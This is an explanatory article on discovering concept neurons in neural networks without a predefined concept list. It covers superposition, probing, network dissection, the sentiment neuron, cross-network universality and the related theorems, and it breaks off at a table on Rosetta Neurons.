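# Finding concept neurons when the relevant concepts are not known in advance

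## Concept neurons, and what a list of concepts leaves out

A concept neuron is a single unit of a trained neural network whose output closely tracks one property that people can recognise, such as past tense or text inside parentheses. Researchers look for these neurons because they offer a direct way to read what a network has learned. Engineers choose the task and the training data, but they don't design the internal representation that forms during training. The search is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of networks. Most search methods start from a named concept and look for the neurons that respond to it. They miss any concept that nobody thought to name, so some researchers have developed methods that don't need a list of concepts.

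### Neurons, activations and correlation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and it outputs a single number for each input, called its activation. A language network processes text as a sequence of words or pieces of words, so a neuron has one activation for each word or piece.

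The definition of a neuron varies a little between papers. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, define it as any one dimension of the vector that a network computes for a word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the term for layers where the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, because the architecture favours individual coordinates over other directions only in those layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, these neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, the parts of the network that process each word position on its own. The choice of definition can affect how many units are needed to explain a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the units that the model Llama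 3.1 8B relies on when it makes a verb agree with its subject. They needed about 100 times fewer units when they counted the hidden units of the MLP blocks than when they counted the coordinates of the same blocks' outputs.

A small invented example shows what activations look like. Two neurons from two separately trained networks read the sentence "Members (all five) agreed", with each bracket counted as a word:

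| | Members | ( | all | five | ) | agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 3 | −1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 4 |

Neuron A is high inside the parentheses and low outside them. Neuron B has the opposite pattern on a different scale. Pearson correlation measures how closely two such rows rise and fall together:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

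Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two neurons' activations on word i, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the sentence, 0.5 and 0. The numerator is −5.6. The squared deviations add up to 0.62 for neuron A and 52 for neuron B, so the denominator is √(0.62 × 52), or about 5.68, and r is about −0.99. The value of r always lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Multiplying one neuron's activations by a positive constant leaves r unchanged, and reversing their sign only reverses the sign of r, so researchers who compare networks often ignore the sign. Six words are far too few for a real comparison, because unrelated neurons can easily correlate strongly by chance.

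### Concepts, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A concept is a property of the input that a person can recognise and describe, such as "plural noun". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly, for any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, and point out that a network may hold such units for which people have no words. The narrower sense suits a search that ends with a person describing a neuron. It still leaves many concepts to find, because people can easily recognise a concept that nobody had thought to list.

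Neurons track concepts to varying degrees, so calling one a concept neuron requires choosing a threshold. Many neurons fail at any reasonable threshold because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two examples from the image classifier ResNet50: a neuron highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, and another active on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Such neurons seem to be common in language models too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation. GPT-4 is now several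 generations old, and a better explainer might raise that figure.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to represent five features of its input in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so each active feature looks slightly like its neighbours, but this causes little error if features rarely occur together.

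The LessWrong essay warns against equating polysemanticity, which is an observation about neurons, with superposition, which is a hypothesis about its cause. A neuron can look polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. One reader's comment on the essay imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy in a model. Activation along this direction rises when a system gets warmer and when two separated gases mix. The researcher concludes that the direction responds to unrelated things because they don't have in mind the single concept it tracks, entropy.

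### Searching with a list

Dalvi and colleagues describe a typical list-based search in language networks. They used standard software to label each word in 20,000 sentences with its part of speech and other properties. They then ran the sentences through a trained network, such as a translation system, and recorded every neuron's activation on every word. Next they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They used logistic regression, which gives each neuron one weight per label, so the neurons with the largest weights for "verb" are the candidates for encoding verbs. During training they penalised both the absolute size and the square of the weights. The first penalty pushes the weights of all but a few neurons to zero, and the second keeps correlated neurons together.

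A search can also score each neuron directly, without training anything. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares two such scores with several kinds of probe. The simpler score is a neuron's average activation on words that have the concept minus its average on all other words. For neuron A in the table and the concept "part of a parenthesis, brackets included", the score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The other score, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of words where the neuron exceeds a threshold and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. With a threshold of 0.5, neuron A exceeds this on three of the four words in the parenthesis and on no other words, so its IoU is 3/4.

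The standard example in computer vision is network dissection, which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged several image collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and added an automatically generated colour name for every pixel. They then tested each unit against 1,197 visual concepts. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, marked the regions above that level, and computed the IoU between those regions and the regions labelled with each concept. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This IoU threshold is low, but they found that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

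Their experiments also gave a reason to study single neurons. If concepts lay in every direction of a layer's activation space, any random mixture of neurons would be as easy to interpret as a single neuron. One experiment tested this on 256 units of an image network by applying a random rotation, which mixes the units without losing information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so at least in that network, individual neurons were easier to interpret than random mixtures of them.

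Fan and colleagues found that probes can be accurate even on randomly chosen neurons, so a good score from a list-based search doesn't by itself show that the chosen neurons encode the concept. In the language model BERT, probes for parts of speech reached an average accuracy of 81% with 30 random neurons and 92% with 100, compared with 95% and 98% for the best selection method. Part of the accuracy therefore comes from the probe's own training and from information spread thinly over the whole layer.

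### Two limits of a list

The first limit is that every concept needs labelled examples, which take work to produce, especially when the labels are pixel-level. More efficient recent methods still need them. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) look for what they also call concept neurons in a version of GPT-2. To find the ones for hate speech, they needed 2,000 sentences labelled as hateful and a list of hate-related words chosen in advance. Automatic labelling software removes much of the labelling work for grammar in well-studied languages, but only for the properties its developers built in.

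The second limit is that, even if labels were free, the search could only return concepts already on the list. David Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept missing from their data, and their test with human raters gives an idea of how often this happens. They used units that people had already managed to describe. In the first layer of an image network, raters accepted 82% of the human descriptions but only 37% of the labels from network dissection. In the fifth layer, the figures were 91% and 71%. They attribute the poor first-layer result to their list, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of that layer's units.

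*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Anthony Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the problem. It studies networks trained to translate United Nations documents from English into five other languages. One neuron had a strongly negative activation on numbers, but only when they started a sentence. It responded to "31" in a paragraph that opens "31 . Recognizes the important contribution", but not to the date "21 October 2013" later in the same paragraph. Ordinary words at the start of a sentence had little effect on it. Bau and colleagues concluded that the neuron detects the start of list items, which makes sense for documents full of numbered paragraphs.

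A linguist's list of concepts would probably include "number" and might include "first word of the sentence", but neither would reveal this neuron. Suppose that a text contains 300 numbers and 400 sentence openings, that 20 words are both, and that the neuron responds to exactly those 20. Its IoU is then 20/300, or 0.07, for "number" and 20/400, or 0.05, for "first word of the sentence". A researcher would pass over the neuron because it matches both concepts poorly, even though it perfectly detects numbers that open a sentence.

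Combining entries would extend the list, and Fan and colleagues cite earlier work that explains neurons this way. "Number and first word" would then succeed. However, the 1,197 concepts of network dissection already form more than 700,000 pairs, and a combination helps only if all its parts are on the list. Anthony Bau and colleagues found the neuron without any labels. They hypothesized that different networks learn similar properties, so they ranked neurons by how strongly each correlated with neurons in other translation networks, then looked at the activations of those near the top. They say it would be hard to devise a labelled task for this behaviour "without knowing what to look for".

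The same concern shapes current work on large language models. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) object that studies built on a few hand-picked prompts assume a model's computations follow human task categories. They searched ten million varied prompts for groups of neurons that matter together, and only then examined what each group does. They found, for example, a pair of neurons that lowers the probability of the word "fraction", which few people would have thought to list. Barez and colleagues judge that discovery methods may be more useful for AI safety than methods that require the concepts upfront, because the main worry there is often an unforeseen failure.

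### The sentiment neuron

Researchers have also found concept neurons by chance. In the best-known case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a classifier on the network's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favours using few units. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and then found one that tracked sentiment almost by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a simple threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

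The discovery of the sentiment neuron differs from that of the number neuron. Sentiment was a familiar concept with plenty of labelled data, and the surprise was that a single neuron encoded so much of it. Without those labels, the team might never have noticed the neuron.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, later found that the other neurons also hold plenty of information about sentiment. When they removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%, and accuracy on another dataset rose slightly. Classifiers built on 100 random neurons usually beat one built on the sentiment neuron alone. When they retrained the network from scratch, a strongly predictive neuron appeared again, this time with the opposite sign.

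This doesn't settle whether the network itself uses the neuron, because Donnelly and Roegiest altered only the classifier. In a more relevant experiment, Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron's value while the network generated text. The reviews it produced were mostly positive when the value was positive and mostly negative when it was negative.

### Three questions and a procedure

The sentiment neuron shows why it helps to keep three questions apart. One is which neurons deserve attention, since a large network has far too many for anyone to inspect. Another is whether the network uses a given neuron, which correlations cannot establish. To find out, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and watch the output, for example by ablation, which means switching the neuron off. There is also the question of what the neuron encodes. A neuron can matter a great deal to the output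 and still resist description, and a neuron with an obvious meaning may make little difference. A search without a list takes the questions in this order and leaves the naming of concepts until late:

1. Choose several networks trained separately on the same task, and a large, varied set of inputs.
2. Run every network on the same inputs and record the activation of each neuron.
3. Rank the neurons by how well they match neurons in the other networks. If only one network is available, use a different ranking.
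4. Ablate the top-ranked neurons and check that the output suffers more than it does after ablating low-ranked or random ones.
5. Look at the inputs that produce each top neuron's strongest activations, write down a description of what they share, and test it on new inputs.
6. If a concept turns out to be spread over many neurons, search for combinations of neurons instead, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into simpler parts.

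## Why networks that solve the same task should encode the same concepts

The search ranks neurons by how well they match neurons in other networks, so it depends on separately trained networks having something in common. The reason to expect this is a short argument:

1. A task requires different outputs for certain inputs.
2. Any network that solves the task must give those inputs different activations.
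3. Separately trained networks that solve the task therefore make the same distinctions.
4. Where people would recognise a distinction as a concept, each network has a neuron that encodes it.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, sum up the resulting strategy as "look for that which is universal". The argument's claim about distinctions is easy to prove, but its claim about neurons holds only under further conditions.

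### Different outputs require different activations

Take a layer that all information must pass through on its way to the output. Let h(x) be the list of the layer's activations on input x, and let F be everything the network computes afterwards, so that the output is F(h(x)). The proof takes two lines:

If h(x) = h(x′), then F(h(x)) = F(h(x′)).
So if the outputs for x and x′ differ, h(x) and h(x′) must differ too.

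This holds for any seed, architecture or training method. If a network translates "she holds a meeting" and "she held a meeting" differently, the two sentences must produce different activations in every such layer. For text, h(x) must include the activations on every word, because the difference may appear at a word after the verb.

Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output. The final output is then F(h(x), s(x)), where s(x) is the information that bypasses the layer. The pair has to differ between the two inputs, but h(x) and h(x′) can be identical if s(x) and s(x′) differ. In a transformer, a skip connection runs around every MLP block. The proof therefore covers the running total that leaves each block, taken over all word positions, but not the neurons inside the block, which most searches examine. The same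 information can also take several routes. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 whose activation depends on a word's position in the text, although the model's input already includes that position.

### The difference need not be linear or sit in one neuron

The proof does not establish what form the difference takes. Suppose a layer has two neurons that each output 1 or −1, and a concept is present exactly when the two outputs are equal. The layer distinguishes every input that has the concept from every input that lacks it. But no threshold on a weighted sum of the two outputs can separate these inputs, because the sum averages zero over the two cases with the concept and over the two without it. A later layer can still compute the concept with a nonlinear function.

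Even a linear difference may be spread across several neurons. In the invented example below, two networks encode whether a verb is plural and whether it is past. The first network has one neuron for each concept. The second has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees, so its neurons output (plural + past)/√2 and (past − plural)/√2, where each concept is 1 or −1.

| Verb form | Network 1, neuron 1 | Network 1, neuron 2 | Network 2, neuron 1 | Network 2, neuron 2 |
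|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural, past | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| plural, present | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| singular, past | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| singular, present | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Both layers hold the same information. The next layer of network 2 can recover "plural" by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 and dividing by √2, and its weights can include this step without extra computation. But neither neuron in network 2 encodes a concept on its own. Neuron 1 outputs 0 for both plural present and singular past verbs, which share neither number nor tense. If the four verb forms are equally frequent, the correlation between any neuron in one network and any neuron in the other has an absolute value of 0.71. Neurons in two networks can therefore correlate fairly highly even when one of the networks has no concept neurons.

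Training doesn't seem to produce all such rotations equally often, since a random rotation removed most of the concept detectors in the network dissection experiment. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) similarly notes that many configurations of a linear network compute the same function, yet trained networks often resemble brain recordings, down to the properties of single neurons. Something besides the task must therefore limit which configurations training produces.

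### Conditions for a linear encoding

Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove theorems about what narrows it in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that each input x comes from a list z of n hidden variables, such as the size and colour of an object in a picture. An unknown function, which may be highly nonlinear but loses no information, turns z into x. The network turns x into m activations, h(z), and a final set of weights U turns these into a score for each label. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. They also assume that the true label probabilities are softmax(W\*z) for some matrix W\*. The rank of this matrix, n′, is the number of independent combinations of the hidden variables that affect the labels.

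If the layer has at least n′ neurons, every network that reaches the lowest possible expected loss satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*.

Here A is a fixed matrix that mixes the variables, and ν(z) is a leftover part that the final weights cancel out, so it can take any form without affecting the output. The rest of the layer is a linear mixture of the variables, however complicated the relationship between the variables and the input. Variables with no effect on the labels may be missing from the mixture.

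The proof strengthens the two-line argument. With enough neurons, the lowest loss requires exactly the right probability for every label, and not just different outputs for different inputs. For any two labels y and y′, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then be right as well, which gives

(u_y − u_y′) · h(z) = (w\*_y − w\*_y′) · z,

where u_y and w\*_y are the rows of U and W\* for label y. Each pair of labels supplies one linear equation for h(z). Together the equations fix the part of h(z) that affects the output as a linear function of z.

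A related theorem compares two networks directly, without mentioning hidden variables. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) considers two models that assign identical probabilities to every label on every input. If the first model's label vectors span its whole activation space, then f(x) = Af′(x) for some matrix A, where f and f′ are the two models' activations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that independently trained models almost never have exactly equal output probabilities, even with the same training data. It examines which measures of distance between outputs guarantee similar activations when the outputs are only close.

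The linear result also fails when a layer has fewer than n′ neurons. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best encoding is then generally nonlinear. They checked this on artificial data with eight relevant dimensions by training linear and nonlinear encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 neurons. The nonlinear encoders did better with up to six neurons, and both kinds were nearly perfect with eight or ten.

### Conditions for one neuron per variable

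A linear mixture still permits the 45-degree rotation, since A can be any matrix of the right rank. To get one neuron per variable, Zhou and Klindt add several conditions. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as there are variables, and all the variables must matter to the labels. Neither the variables nor the activations can be negative. There must also be an energy cost: among all networks with the lowest loss and a given amount of variation within each label, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation. The result is then

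h(z) = DPz,

where P reorders the variables and D multiplies each by a positive number. Every neuron encodes one variable, and every variable has one neuron.

A small calculation shows why the energy cost and the ban on negative activations work together. Take two independent variables that each have mean 1 and variance 1, and compare three neurons with variance 1:

| Neuron | Mean | Average squared activation | Can it be negative? |
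|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ | 1.4 | 2.96 | No |
| 0.8z₁ − 0.6z₂ | 0.2 | 1.04 | Yes |

A neuron's average squared activation is the variance of its activation plus the square of the mean. Mixing two variables with positive weights raises the mean, so the average squared activation is higher than when the neuron encodes only one of them. Mixing them with opposite signs would give the lowest value, but this is ruled out because it would make the activation negative on some inputs. Of the remaining options, encoding a single variable gives the lowest value.

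The theorem also assumes that all labels in the data are equally common. Given the label, the variables must be independent and follow exponential distributions, and their combined entropy must be the same for every label. Zhou and Klindt tested how much the assumptions matter in small networks with five variables by measuring the average correlation between each variable and its matched neuron. The correlation was 0.994 when all the assumptions held and 0.968 when the variables were moderately dependent. Flipping each variable's sign at random half the time lowered it to 0.049. Allowing negative activations lowered it only to 0.968, provided that training still penalised large weights.

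Even under favourable conditions, training may not find the best solution. Without weight decay, the penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 training runs reached an average correlation of 0.9 within a million updates. All 10 did with the strongest penalty tested. Weight decay is common in practice, so this condition is realistic. It is much less realistic to assume that a layer has exactly as many neurons as there are variables, because nobody knows how many variables lie behind ordinary text or images, and a match would be a coincidence. If superposition is common, the variables outnumber the neurons. Zhou and Klindt prove that sparse methods can sometimes recover the individual variables from the mixture in that case.

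### Matches between trained networks

The theorems apply to the layer that feeds the final weights, so networks should agree most in their late layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, found roughly this pattern in image classifiers that differed only in their seed. They looked for pairs of neuron groups, one from each network, in which every neuron was close to a linear mixture of the neurons in the other group. Most convolutional layers had very few neurons in such groups, but layers near the output sometimes matched well. They attributed this to the fact that two accurate networks must have similar outputs, so they didn't count it as evidence of similar internal representations. The linear theorem relies on the same fact and gives no reason to expect agreement in earlier layers.

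Wang and colleagues also found almost no matches between single neurons or small groups, even near the output. They left open whether their choice of measure explained this result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists many studies that found similar representations across seeds, widths, architectures and even training tasks, and notes that researchers still debate which similarity measure suits which purpose. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks share some representations, but argues that they also differ systematically, which contradicts the stronger claim that all networks converge on the same representations.

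Zhou and Klindt tested single neurons more directly. If a neuron encodes one hidden variable, another network that has separated out the same variable should contain a counterpart. Using 50,000 images, they compared neurons in late layers of four image networks (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers). They gave each neuron an automated interpretability score, which is high for neurons with selective responses, and measured the neuron's strongest correlation with any neuron in each of the other networks. In all twelve directed pairs of networks, more interpretable neurons tended to have more strongly correlated counterparts.

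The same relation appeared among the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, but it was weaker. Zhou and Klindt gave these models one word at a time, so the test could not detect neurons that depend on context, such as a neuron for text inside parentheses. They also compared recordings from two macaques, with 58 neurons from one and 110 from the other, in a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. Both animals saw the same 3,200 images. The correlation between a neuron's interpretability and the quality of its counterpart was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.099) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Neither correlation is statistically significant, so the recordings don't establish that the pattern extends to brains.

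In image networks, neurons with good counterparts in other networks also tended to be easier to interpret, which supports the search strategy. These results are weaker evidence for the theorem. The networks learned from natural images with much the same content, so they may agree because of regularities in those images that have little to do with the task.

### Concepts that a task requires and concepts that merely help

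Comparing networks trained on different tasks can help to separate the effect of the task from that of the data. It also exposes a gap in the argument, because the two-line proof concerns pairs of inputs, whereas a concept covers many inputs. A network that copies English sentences must distinguish "held" from "hold", but it can do so by recording which word it has read, without representing anything that "held" and "published" have in common. A network that translates into French has to choose verb forms, and tense affects this choice in a similar way for thousands of verbs. It could memorise each verb separately, but would then do badly on verbs that were rare in training.

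Anthony Bau and colleagues found a neuron in one of their English–Arabic translation networks that tends to be positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs such as "published". They then looked for its best match in each of their 17 other networks, all of which read English. Most of these had been trained on different sentences, and three were autoencoders, which were trained only to reproduce the English sentence.

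| Output language | Strongest correlation with the tense neuron, one value per network |
|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.57 |
| French | −0.69, −0.58, −0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.56, 0.36, 0.22 |
| Russian | −0.50, −0.39, −0.29 |
| Chinese | −0.51, −0.30, −0.18 |
| English (copying only) | −0.33, −0.19, −0.03 |

The best match reached 0.66 in another Arabic network and 0.69 in absolute value in a French one, but no more than 0.33 in the autoencoders. Bau and colleagues conclude that tense emerges in networks that translate but not in those that copy. They suggest that the correlations for Chinese are somewhat lower because Chinese verbs don't mark tense explicitly. The evidence for this suggestion is thin, since the average absolute correlation is 0.33 for Chinese, against 0.38 for Spanish and 0.39 for Russian, and the best Chinese match is slightly stronger than the best Russian one. The gap between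 translating and copying is clearer, with an average of 0.18 for the autoencoders, but it rests on three autoencoders and a single starting neuron. A low correlation also doesn't show that the autoencoders lack information about tense, because they might spread it over many neurons.

Other concepts help with a task but are not necessary, because something correlated with them works almost as well. Suppose 90% of the past-tense verbs in a text end in "-ed". A network that tracks the ending will handle most of them correctly, and may score almost as well overall as one that tracks tense. The two differ only on words such as "held", which is past tense without the ending, and "hundred", which has the ending but is not a verb. So a task requires a concept only if good performance depends on it and nothing else in the input can replace it.

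The tense neuron seems to be partly a shortcut of this kind. It responds correctly to "held", so it doesn't rely on endings alone. But it is also weakly positive on nouns such as "videos" and "punishments", presumably because their final "s" resembles the ending of "recognizes". All 18 networks processed the letters of English words in the same way, so they could easily have learned the same shortcut. A good match between networks is evidence that they share some property, but that property may only correlate with the concept a researcher has in mind.

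### Four senses of universality

The word "universality" covers several claims about what networks have in common, and the argument supports some of them much better than others. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses:

| Sense | What the networks share | Support from the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same outputs for the same inputs | The argument assumes this |
| Algorithmic | The same steps of computation | None |
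| Representational | The same information in their activations | Strong, for distinctions that the task requires |
| Implementation | Individual parts with the same role, such as a neuron for French text | Only under extra conditions, such as exact capacity and an energy cost |

The argument infers representational universality (networks encode the same information) from functional universality (they solve the same task). By Zhou and Klindt's first theorem, the shared information also has a shared linear form. Searching for matching neurons requires a stronger claim, universality of implementation. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of neurons met their standard for this kind of universality in GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed.

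They add that each of the four senses is a matter of degree. For example, Bau and colleagues measured how well the best single neuron in each of 15 translation networks detects words inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, using F₁, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. In 13 networks the best neuron scored between 0.54 and 0.76, well ahead of the second best. In the other two, the best neurons scored only 0.37 and 0.38, and the second best scored almost as high. So most of the networks had a neuron dedicated to the concept, but two did not, although they were trained in the same way.

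Barez and colleagues divide universality more coarsely into weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality, where they also converge on the same representations. They judge that each holds in some settings and fails in others. The best-known dispute on the subject is about networks that seem to share a representation but use it differently, a case that the names "weak" and "strong" would not lead a reader to expect.

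### One task, several algorithms

The dispute concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a 59-hour clock. The networks usually placed the numbers on circles, with each number a at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59. The whole number k is the frequency, and it determines the order of the numbers around the circle. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust finding across studies of this task.

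Zhong and colleagues identified two ways of using the circles. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires multiplication, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it falls in, which requires only absolute values. The two algorithms give a possible answer c the following scores:

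Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores peak at the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle. On a clock face, 10 and 4 are opposite each other, and so are 9 and 3. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the Pizza algorithm cannot distinguish 10 + 4 from 9 + 3. Using several circles solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate with a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

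To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies when the difference a − b is fixed, and divided this by the score's total variation. The ratio was 0.85 for a transformer with ordinary attention, which they classed as a Clock, and 0.17 for one with constant attention, which they classed as a Pizza. They concluded that small changes in design or initial weights can lead to qualitatively different algorithms, even with the same training data.

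Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reject this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They studied all the neurons of the same frequency together, in hundreds of networks. In both kinds of transformer, the first-layer values of these neurons before the nonlinear function formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. Two dimensions explained over 99% of their variation. In a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, the values formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions. Because the disc is a linear projection of the torus, they place all these networks in one family. They also argue that the Clock doesn't arise in practice.

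The dispute is unresolved. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports ratios between 0.976 and 0.990 for modular addition across all seeds and learning rules tested, which is far from the Pizza range. But these ratios don't prove that the networks use the Clock, because the torus networks of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also lack the dependence on a − b.

There is also evidence that networks solve other tasks in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that one team proposed a single algorithm for a family of tasks that includes combining permutations, or reorderings. A second team trained networks on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), where the task was to process nested brackets, one seed produced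 a network that was about as accurate as the others on distant brackets but relied on attention in its first layer instead of its second.

A difference in frequency can matter more to a neuron search than a difference in algorithm. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three transformers to add numbers on a clock with 53 hours (modular addition). All three learned to rotate around circles, but the task doesn't require any particular frequency, and the networks used different ones. Waves of different frequencies have zero correlation over all the numbers on the clock. A neuron that follows a frequency found in only one network may therefore have no counterpart in the others, even though it is essential to its own network and all three work in the same way. With much longer training under weight decay, the networks came to use nearly all of the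 26 possible frequencies, and the mismatch shrank.

Schiffman also found that networks can share information without encoding it in individual neurons. In each of three transformers trained to predict a simple random sequence of four symbols, three of the 64 dimensions were enough for the task, and removing them reduced accuracy to chance. These dimensions lay in nearly unrelated directions in the different networks, as expected, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. But after the best linear transformation, their activations had a correlation of about 0.99. In six language models from four families, Schiffman found that a single direction controls whether a verb agrees with a singular or a plural subject. Reversing the activation along this direction made the models choose the wrong verb form. The direction combines many units, so comparing single neurons could miss it even though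 all six models share the concept.

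## Choosing the networks and inputs to compare

A match between two neurons is informative only if the two networks could have turned out differently. Two copies of the same network, for example, will always match perfectly. Researchers therefore have to decide what should differ between the networks and which inputs they should all process before computing any correlations.

### What may differ between the networks

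Gurnee and colleagues list many possible differences, including the seed, the network's size and architecture, the content and order of the training data, and the training method. They varied only the seed. They assumed that this is the smallest change, so their result gives a rough upper bound on the similarity to expect after larger ones. Each kind of difference rules out a different explanation for a match:

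| What differs | What a match makes unlikely | What may still explain the match |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | An accident of the initial weights or the order of the data | A quirk of the shared data, architecture or task |
| Sample of data from one source | A quirk of particular documents | A habit of the source, such as numbering its paragraphs |
| Source of data | A quirk of one source | The shared architecture or task |
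| Architecture | A quirk of one architecture | The shared data or task |
| Task | A need specific to one task | Regularities in the inputs |

If the same cookie notice appears thousands of times in the training text, every network trained on that text may develop a neuron for it, and comparing networks with different seeds will not show that the neuron reflects a quirk of the text. Shared design has a similar effect. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of each text, which is a convention of these models rather than a concept in language.

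Networks trained on different data or tasks should have fewer matching neurons, but each match is better evidence of a general concept. Comparing networks across tasks misses concepts that only one task needs. A missing match can also be informative, as with the tense neuron that had only weak counterparts in networks that copy English.

The networks should also train separately from the start. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent inherit its neurons, so their neurons will match even if the parent's were accidents of its training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that language models' predictions differ less when the models share a larger part of their training before splitting.

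### Eighteen translation networks

Anthony Bau and colleagues varied both the data and the task. They trained three networks to translate English into each of Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and three more to copy English. Each network in a group of three learned from a different 500,000-sentence part of the United Nations corpus. All 18 had the same architecture, a two-layer recurrent network that reads a sentence in order. They compared only the 500 neurons in the top layer of each network's encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, for a total of 9,000 neurons.

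Because every network reads English, all of them can process the same test sentences. A neuron in an English–Arabic network can have counterparts in two other English–Arabic networks, twelve networks that translate into other languages and three that copy their input. A neuron with counterparts only in the other Arabic networks probably reflects something that Arabic requires, while one with counterparts in all 17 more likely reflects something about reading English.

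The design cannot separate general concepts from patterns specific to United Nations documents. For example, the neuron for numbers that open a list item might have a counterpart in every network compared but be rare in networks trained on novels. Bau and colleagues note that their method could also compare networks from different stages of training. Comparing stages of a single run would be a weaker test, because later stages inherit neurons from earlier ones.

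### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, compared image networks that differ much more in architecture and task:

| Network | Task | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Name the object in an image | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50, DINO-ViT | Learn from images without labels | ImageNet |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | ImageNet |
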